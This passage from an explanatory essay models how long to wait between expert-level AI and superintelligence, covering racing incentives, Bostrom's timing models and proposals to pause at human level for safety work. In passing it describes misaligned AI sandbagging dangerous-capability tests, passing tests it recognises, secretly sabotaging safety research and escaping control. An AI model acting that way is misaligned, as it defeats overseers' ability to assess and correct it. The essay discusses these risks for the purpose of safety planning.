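Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. The sensitivity *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a rule binds all the companies equally, none can gain by overtaking, and the threshold drops to 0.25%. Racing companies would therefore reject a month of delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by 5%, although all would be better off if everyone accepted it.

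| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff in the model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that three racing companies would move at that speed. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. If the assumed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%. The model also gives each company its own fixed supply of chips. Real companies that merged could pool their chips, which might cancel some of the slowdown from having fewer competitors.

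One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the rule would achieve. Gan also finds that companies would slow down on their own if they all published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late or keep some work private, and publication would also help foreign competitors and less careful developers.

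The companies in Gan's model start out even, so the model doesn't show what a company with a large lead would do. Such a company can extend the interval by up to the length of its lead before its rival catches up. A four-month lead lets it stretch a three-month interval to seven months, more than doubling the time for safety work. The same lead would lengthen a two-year interval by only 17%.

A company that uses all four months of its lead finishes at the same time as its rival, which results in two superintelligences instead of one. It may also misjudge how far ahead it is, since rapid progress could happen inside a competitor's laboratory, out of outsiders' sight, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Holding a visible lead for long may also be unsafe, because countries that expect to fall behind could resort to sabotage or even missile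 strikes, according to *Against racing to AGI*. Sabotage might slow the leading project, but it would also give that project a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

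## A model that divides the risk between the two stages

A longer interval gives people more time to make superintelligence safe, but it also exposes them to expert-level AI for longer. A simple model can show when extra time starts to add more risk than it removes, and which stage carries more of the risk at that point.

### The formula

Suppose expert-level AI causes takeover at a constant hazard rate *h* during an interval of *T* years. Superintelligence then arrives and brings a one-time takeover risk, *p*(*T*). This risk would be *p*₀ if superintelligence arrived immediately, and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate *s*:

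*p*(*T*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*sT*)

People have to get through both stages, so:

probability of no takeover = e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))

The first stage contributes 1 − e^(−*hT*) to the total risk. The second contributes e^(−*hT*) × *p*(*T*), because superintelligence can cause a takeover only if none has happened yet. The model assumes that the danger ends once superintelligence has arrived safely.

Bostrom credits a minimal model like this one to Binder (2021), who traded accumulated background risk against the one-off risk from superintelligence. Here, *h* covers only the danger from expert-level AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the same division for technology in general, treating state risk and transition risk separately in a model of economic growth. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could improve humanity's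 long-run chances by shortening a dangerous period, even if it made that period more dangerous while it lasted.

### The best length

Consider waiting one more day. The extra day helps if superintelligence would have caused a takeover without that day's safety work, and the chance of this is proportional to *s* × *p*. It hurts if expert-level AI causes a takeover that day in a world where superintelligence would have been safe, and the chance of this is proportional to *h* × (1 − *p*). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

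*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*s*

The step risk at that point is *h*/(*h* + *s*), and the interval that reaches it lasts ln(*p*₀ × (*h* + *s*)/*h*)/*s* years.

The starting risk, *p*₀, affects how long people should wait but not how safe superintelligence should be when they stop waiting. If *h* is 2% a year and *s* is 0.5, they should wait until the step risk falls to about 3.8%. This takes 4.7 years from a starting risk of 40%, and 6.1 years from 80%. People who disagree about *p*₀ but agree about *h* and *s* can therefore agree on a safety standard, even though they expect to meet it at different times.

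Actors who face different dangers may disagree on the standard. If a government also sees a 5% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that superintelligence would prevent, it would use 7% instead of 2% for *h* and stop waiting when the step risk was still about 12%.

### A worked example

The table uses three invented values: a starting risk of 40%, a hazard rate of 2% a year, and an *s* of 0.5, which cuts the step risk by about 39% a year.

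| Length of the interval | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.5% | 35% | 36% |
| One year | 2.0% | 24% | 26% |
| Two years | 3.9% | 14% | 18% |
| 3.5 years | 6.8% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 4.7 years | 8.9% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Ten years | 18% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Fifteen years | 26% | 0.02% | 26% |

In this example, the peak moves from the second stage to the first when the interval reaches about 3.5 years, but the total risk keeps falling until the interval reaches 4.7 years. Between those two lengths, a longer interval would still reduce the total risk, even though most of the risk is already in the first stage. At 4.7 years, the best length, the first stage has more than twice as much risk as the second.

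If *s* is much larger than *h*, then at the best interval length, the first stage carries more of the risk than the second whenever waiting has cut the step risk to less than about 37% of its starting value. A peak in the first stage can therefore be a sign that people used the interval well.

The same total risk can also come from different stages. A one-year interval and a fifteen-year interval both carry a 26% risk, but almost all of it comes from superintelligence in the one-year case and from expert-level AI in the fifteen-year case. People need better alignment methods for superintelligence in the first case and better control of the systems they already have in the second.

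The exact optimum matters little, because any interval between about 3.4 and 6.4 years keeps the total risk within one percentage point of the minimum. Making the interval far too short adds more risk than making it too long by the same amount. An interval 3.7 years shorter than the optimum raises the total risk to 26%, while one 3.7 years longer raises it to about 16%.

### If the hazard rate changes

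The hazard rate could grow as capable systems spread and people come to depend on them. The rule for the best length stays the same, except that *h* is the rate when people decide whether to keep waiting.

If the rate starts at 2% and grows continuously at 35% a year, the best length drops from 4.7 years to about 2.8. At that length, each stage contributes about 9% risk. People who waited 4.7 years because they expected a constant rate would face a total risk of 24%, compared with 18% if they waited about 2.8 years.

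If the rate instead falls by 35% a year, the best interval lasts about fifteen years and the total risk is only 5.5%, nearly all of it in the first stage. Whether the hazard rate rises or falls therefore changes the best length by a factor of more than five.

### If safety work achieves little

If *s* is zero, waiting only adds risk. With a step risk of 40% and a hazard rate of 2% a year, a ten-year interval raises the total risk from 40% to 51%. Waiting initially lowers the total risk only if *s* exceeds *h* × (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀, which is 3% a year in this example.

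Just above that threshold, waiting helps very little. With *s* at 5% a year, the best interval lasts 6.7 years but lowers the total risk only from 40% to 38%. Most people would find it hard to justify that delay for a reduction of two percentage points, particularly since a slight overestimate of *s* would eliminate the gain.

The threshold assumes a constant *s*, so it can be badly wrong if safety progress starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose *s* is 1% a year for two years, while researchers build the tools they need, and 50% a year afterwards. A decision-maker who looked only at the next month would stop waiting on the first day and accept a 40% risk. Waiting 6.6 years would lower the total risk to about 16%.

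A published model had this problem. The economist Charles Jones modelled how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, so his model covers only the first stage. Houlden's (2024) post *‘The AI Dilemma’* added pauses for safety work to this model. The post was corrected in August 2025 because its code had returned pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, waiting was worthwhile in some cases.

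### Bostrom's measure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest remaining life expectancy, so he counts ordinary deaths during the wait as well as deaths from misaligned AI. He leaves out people not yet born, an approach he calls a person-affecting perspective. He leaves the question of which date would be best for humanity's long-term survival to later work.

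He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, or a death rate of 2.5% a year. An aligned superintelligence would develop treatments that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching immediately and never launching, an immediate launch would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, about the same as the 40 people have without a launch.

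When people can choose the date, remaining life expectancy is:

(1 − e^(−*mT*))/*m* + e^(−*mT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))/*m*′

Here *m* is the present death rate and *m*′ the rate after a successful launch. The first term is the number of years that the average person lives while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the years that follow. Life expectancy is highest when the launch risk has fallen to:

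*p* = (*m* − *m*′)/(*m* + *s*)

Since *m*′ is tiny, this is almost the same as the two-stage rule, except that ordinary deaths replace takeover during the interval. With the inputs from the worked example, the best wait is 4.3 years instead of 4.7. The answers are close only because the two yearly rates, 2.5% and 2%, happen to be similar.

The choice of what to count matters most when expert-level AI is fairly safe. Suppose its hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the starting step risk is 40% and *s* is 0.1. If only catastrophe counts, people should wait 37 years, until the step risk is about 1%. If life expectancy counts, they should wait about seven years and accept a risk of 19%, because most people alive today would die of other causes during a 37-year wait. With a hazard rate of 2% a year, the wait counting only catastrophe would be about nine years.

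Bostrom's basic model includes no extra danger from expert-level AI. Adding a 2% yearly hazard to his 2.5% death rate shortens the best wait in the original worked example to 3.2 years.

### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour short waits

Bostrom calculates the best wait for a wide range of starting risks and rates of safety progress. He expresses progress as the percentage by which the remaining risk falls each year.

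| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Long waits make sense when safety work is slow enough to take years but fast enough to save more lives than are lost during the delay. If the work is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. Waiting also hardly reduces the risk if the work is very slow, while 2.5% of the population still dies each year.

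In the two-stage model, the best interval is also longest at an intermediate value of *s*. With a 2% hazard rate and a 40% starting risk, it is nearly nine years when *s* is about 0.1, zero when *s* is below 0.03, and less than a year when *s* is 5.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, one of which is a misprint. For a 95% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, the printed wait is 14.3 years, but a commenter who rebuilt the model found that it should be about 31.4 years, which matches the result from Bostrom's formula.

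The waits also depend on how people value later years of life. With an 80% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, the best wait rises from 14 years to 76 if people value each later year 3% less than the one before, because the centuries they hope to gain are then worth much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait drops to 27 years. It rises to 32 if people also dislike gambling with their lives, so that an extra decade matters more to someone with few years left than to someone with centuries.

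Even with that caution, the best time to launch under the model can still carry a large risk. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best time is after 8.4 years, when the chance of catastrophe is still about 21%. If progress is 50% a year instead, the best time is after 3.6 years, at a risk of about 4%. How much risk people should accept therefore depends heavily on how quickly they could lower it further.

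### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom's more detailed model has two periods. In the first, developers haven't yet built a system they could deploy as "full AGI", so safety researchers work on weaker systems. The second is a deliberate pause between building such a system and deploying it widely. Bostrom doesn't separate AGI from superintelligence, but his pause roughly matches the interval between early transformative AI and superintelligence if the system is at expert level when it first runs and would become superintelligent when scaled up.

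He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of the pause and slow down later. The early speedup would happen because researchers could finally examine the real system and use it to help them. One of his scenarios divides the pause as follows. The last column shows how far a 50% risk would fall.

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
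| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The next table shows the best pause for different lengths of the period before AGI, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. The starting risk is today's risk, so the longer this period lasts, the less risk remains when the pause begins. These results include the 3% discount, the better life after superintelligence and the dislike of gambling.

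| Time until AGI | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last between a few months and a little over a year. But Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the recommended pauses end at those points because of that assumption. The model is good evidence for pausing while safety work is going unusually fast, but weak evidence that the pause should last about a year. If the fast progress lasted three years, the best pause would probably be longer too.

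In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker can also shorten the period before AGI. If AGI would otherwise take ten years and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up the general approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which here means reaching early transformative AI sooner and then lengthening the interval before superintelligence.

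This advice is weaker if expert-level AI is itself dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, for example because of bioweapons or war. In one variant, he doubles the yearly death rate to 5% during the pause. This increase of 2.5 percentage points is close to the 2% hazard rate in the two-stage example, so this variant comes closest to including the danger of both stages.

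If there is no earlier period, the doubled death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months when the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years when it is 80%. When the starting risk is 50%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years. Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest, though a larger or growing hazard would shorten pauses further.

Medical progress would instead lengthen the best pause. If the yearly death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the pause began, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 50% starting risk, and from 6.3 years to 18 years at an 80% starting risk. Bostrom doubts that near-human AI would quickly lower death rates this much, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach most of the world.

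### Letting tests decide

In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. In a further version, Bostrom makes the risk at the start of the pause uncertain, with 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% all equally likely. Developers run a test whenever safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 64% chance of causing catastrophe would therefore fail about two tests in three.

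Before the first test, the average estimated risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. People can then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In the scenario with no earlier period, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In that scenario, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety progress in the slower part of the pause is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off with tests by Bostrom's measure, because they reach the benefits about two years earlier.

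He therefore recommends a policy that responds to evidence instead of setting a fixed date, but warns that it works only if decision-makers act on the results. His model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests at a predictable rate, but a misaligned system that recognised the tests might pass them all.

### Objections to counting years of life

Many objections in the discussion of Bostrom's paper concern what he counts. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that people also want their children to live happily, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A calculation of years and quality of life leaves out these wishes, even though people who already exist have them.

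Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. He thinks the person-affecting view is worth examining by itself and may be part of a more plausible view, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

The commenter habryka objects more strongly, arguing that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. But habryka points out that people can care more about themselves than about future generations and still care a great deal about extinction. His position seems stronger, since hardly anyone is indifferent to whether humanity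 continues.

The case for haste depends on giving future people almost no weight. One commenter reran the basic model for people with a moderate concern for future generations, who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in the basic table became at least four years. This method finds the longest wait these people would accept, not the best one.

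Another criticism is that average life expectancy treats very different disasters alike. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest measure rates this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets that life expectancy. Most people would find the first outcome monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replies that the simplest model shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. His later models allow for risk aversion, but they still ignore whether humanity has a future.

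Other commenters suggest that less powerful AI, ordinary medicine or preserving people's brains after death might save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress on longevity would justify a longer wait, and says that if people could be made individually and collectively safe, his perspective would favour much slower AI development. This is relevant to a long interval before superintelligence, because expert-level AI might produce some of those medical advances during it.

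In the basic model, people who recalculate the best wait each year keep the same planned launch date, because the starting risk falls while they wait. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. This answers a commenter's worry that they would get the same wait every year and never launch. Bostrom mentions other ways a delay could become endless, for instance if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

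### Dependence between the stages

The two-stage formula assumes that the risk from superintelligence is independent of the risk before it, but both could have the same cause. Suppose alignment is hard in half of possible worlds, with a 4% hazard rate and an 80% starting step risk, and both are zero in the other half. The averages are the same as in the worked example, and the total risk at 4.7 years is 11.7% instead of 12.4%, so a common cause alone makes little difference.

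The risk changes much more if the systems in the first stage affect the safety work. If there is a 10% chance that misaligned systems secretly sabotage all of that work, so that the step risk stays at 40% however long people wait, the second-stage risk at 4.7 years rises from 3.5% to 6.8%, and the total is almost 16%.

### Uncertainty about safety progress

Nobody knows *s*, and putting an average guess into the formula understates the second-stage risk. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The average is still 0.5, but the risk after 4.7 years is about 18%, not the 3.5% the formula gives for *s* = 0.5, because in half the cases waiting does not reduce the risk at all.

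The best interval is then about two and a half years, with a 5% risk in the first stage and 20% in the second. Uncertainty about *s* shortens the best interval and makes the risk peak at superintelligence again. The same result would follow if half of the starting risk came from faults that researchers quickly learn to fix and half from faults they can never fix.

If people learned the true value of *s* after a year and then chose the best remaining wait, the total risk would fall only from about 25% to 24%. The gain is small because knowing that safety work is useless doesn't make superintelligence any safer. The knowledge would help much more if it led people to try a different kind of safety research, or to avoid building superintelligence at all, but the formula includes neither option.

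### Takeoff speed changes more than the length

The formula varies *T* while holding *h* and *s* fixed. This makes sense if people deliberately delay superintelligence without changing anything else, but less so for comparing fast and slow takeoffs, because a faster takeoff also speeds up safety research and may increase the annual risk from expert-level AI.

If takeoff is ten times as fast, the interval shrinks from 4.7 years to about 5.6 months. The table shows how the result then depends on how the other inputs change.

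| Change in the faster takeoff | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work speeds up tenfold, hazard rate unchanged | 0.9% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Safety work speeds up tenfold, hazard rate rises tenfold | 8.9% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Safety work speeds up twofold, hazard rate unchanged | 0.9% | 25% | 26% |
| Safety work speeds up twofold, hazard rate rises tenfold | 8.9% | 23% | 32% |

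In the first case, the faster takeoff is safer. In the second, everything happens ten times as fast, so the total risk and its division between the two stages are the same as in the 4.7-year interval. The last two cases seem more realistic, since extra AI labour can't shorten every step of safety work. In those cases, a fast takeoff is more dangerous, and most of its risk falls at superintelligence.

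## Proposals to stop at human level and use the time for safety

Governments or companies could lengthen the time between early transformative AI and superintelligence by letting AI reach about the level of human experts and then holding it there. AI systems would do safety research during the wait, and people would check the results before anyone built anything much stronger. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 involved one company and lasted weeks, whereas the proposals below would add between a few months and several years. The most ambitious requires the United States and China to stop together.

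### Where to stop

A pause does the most good when AI can speed up safety research considerably but can't yet take over. Carlsmith calls this range a "sweet spot" for using AI to make AI safe. People would have to do most of the research themselves if development stopped below this range, while stopping above it would mean relying on AIs that are already dangerous.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen that uses two thresholds. *Min-H* is the lowest level of general ability at which an aligned AI could manage further AI development and its safety. *Max-C* is the highest level at which people can still control AI without unacceptable sacrifices. If Min-H comes first, people can stop between the two and find out whether they can trust their systems before handing anything over to them. If Max-C comes first, AI becomes uncontrollable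 before it is capable enough to manage its own safety, and people have to rely on weaker systems for help.

The lower part of the range almost certainly exists. In 2026, AI agents that were far too weak to take over found ways to reduce well-understood faults in small models. The upper part is more doubtful, partly because an AI that understands how a misaligned system might deceive its developers also knows how to deceive them itself. Also, if safe handoff requires research that people can't easily check, and AI is bad at that research, AI will reach Min-H only once it is already extraordinary at everything else, including hacking and planning.

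It is also hard to tell when AI has reached the range. Max-C depends on a company's security as well as on the AI, so the same system could be controllable in one data centre and not in another. A misaligned system could also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. And AI might pass through the range very quickly. If the range covers a hundredfold rise in effective compute, AI would cross it in two years at the recent pace, but in two months if effective compute rose tenfold a month. For comparison, OpenAI took 48 days to respond to a single incident. People would therefore have to slow down before they were sure they had reached the range, which is hard without an existing agreement.

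### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It describes a scenario in which the United States follows the group's proposed policy, Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises it year by year.

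In 2029 the United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both fear social upheaval and loss of control, and China also fears what the United States might do with superintelligence. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power has accounted for its holdings. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres. All new training stops, but people can keep using existing models.

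In 2030 training resumes under a shared ceiling on ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. Existing companies still train the models, but in data centres that the other country can audit. They have to publish nearly all their research, which lets outsiders check how they train each model and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Regulators favour progress from more computing power over progress from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published idea.

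In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability. Millions to billions of AI systems work on alignment and other problems. People don't fully trust these systems at first, so the early work aims to produce systems honest enough to do good research without close checking. Those systems then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. The hope is to build a new kind of AI that people understand well enough to prove things about, rather than one that merely behaves well in tests.

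In the scenario, people are confident enough by 2040 to hand over some powers permanently. Alexander describes aligned AI systems getting the final say over a few catastrophic decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Development then continues to superintelligence. Alexander says this happens quickly for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

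In the same scenario without an agreement, AI that dominates top experts arrives in late 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. Plan A lengthens this gap from a few months to about five years. It also adds several years before expert-dominating AI, during which AI gradually approaches the level of top experts and already does much of the world's research.

### Reasons not to wait longer

Alexander gives four reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The first is that agreements between rivals tend to fail. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries no longer have such a treaty, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously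 degrading within ten years.

Adding this estimate to the two-stage model shortens the best interval. A 50% chance of breakdown over ten years is about 7% a year. The calculation assumes that a breakdown sends everyone back to a race in which superintelligence has its original 40% risk, as if no safety work had been done. With the hazard rate at 2% a year and *s* at 0.5, the best interval falls from 4.7 years to about 3.2, the lowest achievable total risk rises from 12% to 19%, and the risk with a ten-year interval rises from 18% to 32%. The assumption is harsh, since some safety methods would survive the end of a treaty, but the results show that risk depends heavily on how long the deal lasts.

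Second, each country could hide some chips. Alexander puts the hidden share at up to 1.5%. In the scenario itself, according to Hamamoto, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights* uses a lower estimate, that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. It still estimates a 20% overall chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act.

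Inspectors also have to become more thorough as the world builds more chips. The scenario's figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents worldwide when the declarations begin, so a secret project with 0.5% of them would have 1.4 million. By 2034 the worldwide total is 60 billion. To rule out a secret project of the same size, inspectors would then have to account for about 99.998% of all chips instead of 99.5%.

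Third, training keeps getting cheaper. Once a university's computers can train dangerous AI, no inspection system can find everyone who might do it.

The last reason is that superintelligence might prevent other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As safety work reduces the risk from AI, these other dangers make up more of the remaining risk. Alexander thinks this reason would allow a somewhat longer wait than the other three, but still decades rather than centuries.

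These reasons conflict with another part of Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' account of its interview with Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. It might have to, since he expects overall that people won't solve the problem in time. But a longer pause makes it more likely that the treaty will collapse and the secret project will succeed, so the pause may end before alignment is solved.

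### What less time would buy

Greenblatt's plans A to D differ mainly in how much time political support allows for safety work. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for slightly different plans, and Eli Lifland estimated the risk of each for a supplement. In the table, the time for safety comes from Greenblatt and the rest from Hamamoto's summary of the supplement. The last column gives the range across five members of the team.

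| Plan | Time for safety | From automated coder to AI that could take over | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About ten years | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: US government secures a lead, in *AI 2040*, by sabotaging China's projects | One to three years | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
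| D: companies race, with a small safety effort | Almost none | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

All these percentages are personal judgements. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover ran from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone works on the problem. Estimates often differ more between people than between plans. For Plan C, Greenblatt's estimate is about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo's is about 70%.

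Lifland's figures suggest that the first few weeks of extra time reduce risk much more than the rest. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, but its risk is 15 percentage points lower. Going from C to B adds one or two years and removes another ten points. However, a company willing to spend part of its lead would probably also be more careful, so the extra month can't explain the whole drop between D and C. Lifland also estimates that Plan A would provide about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, even though its takeoff is only six times as long.

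*Five counterintuitive insights* makes the same point by comparing two ten-year slowdowns. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run version of Plan A, 50% under a crude limit on computing power that makes no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% looks very optimistic next to Lifland's 42% for Plan A, though his figure covers imperfect versions too. The reasoning is still sound, because two countries that trust the deal can use methods that are safer but less efficient. For example, they could ban AI that reasons in a form people can't read and make up for the lost performance with more chips, which a racing company could not do.

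### Where a single company would stop

A company acting alone can delay only for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, and Greenblatt and Larsen's plan assumes a lead of one to twelve months. Under the plan, the company at first continues to build more capable systems, using each new one for safety work. When it reaches Min-H, it stops improving general ability, uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy, and then hands over to them. It saves the rest of its lead so that the AI systems have time to build their successors carefully.

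The case for using the lead so late is that more capable AI does more research in a month. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and keeps one month in reserve. If it stops when AI makes safety research three times as fast, its five-month pause yields 15 months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes safety research thirty times as fast, the same pause yields 150 months' worth. Waiting for training runs and human checks would reduce the second figure more than the first, but the second would probably still be larger. Stopping later also lets the company study systems closer to the ones it will hand over to.

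Stopping at Min-H to work on safety only makes sense if getting there is much less dangerous than going past it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says the plan doesn't state this assumption. If the company loses control before reaching Min-H, it can't use the months it saved for safety work.

The company would stop earlier in three cases:

- It doesn't expect to be able to control systems as capable as Min-H, although the plan would accept some extra danger to save time for the end.
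- It has a large lead, so it can pause early and still have enough time at Min-H.
- Its rivals in China advance mainly by stealing its models and algorithms. Slowing down then costs it little, because the thieves slow down too.

Going beyond Min-H without handing over would help only if AI ability were limiting the research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the limit by then, since smarter systems would have to wait while people checked the work.

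They consider a misaligned takeover arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, which is meant to make the best of too little time. They expect real companies to do worse, by raising AI ability too quickly and then keeping humans nominally in charge for too long. A company could pass Min-H without deciding to, because its staff could no longer follow what the AI systems were doing.

### Stopping before human level

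Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would halt AI development much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous AI research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. The halt would last until AI development could resume without risking extinction, rather than ending at a fixed date or level of ability.

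An earlier halt does not depend on whether the sweet spot exists, and nobody has to control millions of expert-level systems. In the two-stage model, it keeps the hazard rate near zero while people wait. But *s* is probably lower too, because researchers have to work without near-human systems. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares this to studying safety before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then having to discard most of the results.

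*AI 2040* includes a similar option, Plan S, in which research into better algorithms becomes as unacceptable as human cloning. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. The group still prefers Plan A because it expects any shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety progress made by then. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that a longer pause gives a secret project more time.

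One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests making the shutdown last by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the treaty then failed, the race couldn't resume until the industry was rebuilt, which the commenter thinks would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo considers this plausibly as good as Plan A, but he worries that a secret stock of 100,000 chips, insignificant while data centres are common, could give its owner a real advantage once they were gone. The commenter replies that chips mostly wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would be willing to bomb a secret one.

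Whether to stop before human level or at it depends on how long the halt would last and how hard alignment is. If a treaty could hold for fifty years, stopping earlier looks better, since people could still approach human level slowly afterwards. If it would hold for only seven, they would do better to stop at human level, where AI could help with safety research during those years.

### An extra year or two

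Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much less in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for an extra year or two, gained through outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. In the earlier worked example, adding one year to a one-year interval lowers the total risk from 26% to 18%, and adding two lowers it to 14%. A short delay could therefore reduce the risk substantially if the interval would otherwise be short and safety work is as productive as that example assumes.

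Amodei wasn't alone. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In August the AI Futures Project also moved towards starting at home. Hamamoto reports its four tentative options for American law:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally;
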